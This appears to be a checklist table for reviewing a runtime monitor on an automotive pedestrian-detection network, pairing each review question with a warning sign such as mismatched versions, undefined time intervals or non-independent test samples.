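| Which data requirement, dataset and network version does it rest on? | The versions differ from those in the car |
| Can the car measure every part of the condition? | A signal is missing, or exists only for pedestrians the network has detected |
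| Do the annotators and the monitor define the condition in the same way? | Nobody has asked the data team |
| Are missed detections and false alarms limited separately? | There is only an accuracy figure, or a rate without a unit such as drives or hours |
| Does the time limit fit the shortest relevant encounter? | The start or end of the interval is undefined |
| What can the function still do after the alarm, and when does it recover? | The alarm removes protection without reducing a greater risk |
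| Did the testers use independent examples and an independent reference? | Successive frames count as separate samples, or a sensor serves as its own reference |
| Do the results hold for each important group of pedestrians? | One group accounts for most of the wrong rejections |
| Does every limit match the one in the test report? | The two documents contain different numbers |
| Which changes require a new test, and who decides? | The owner is a department, or has left the company |
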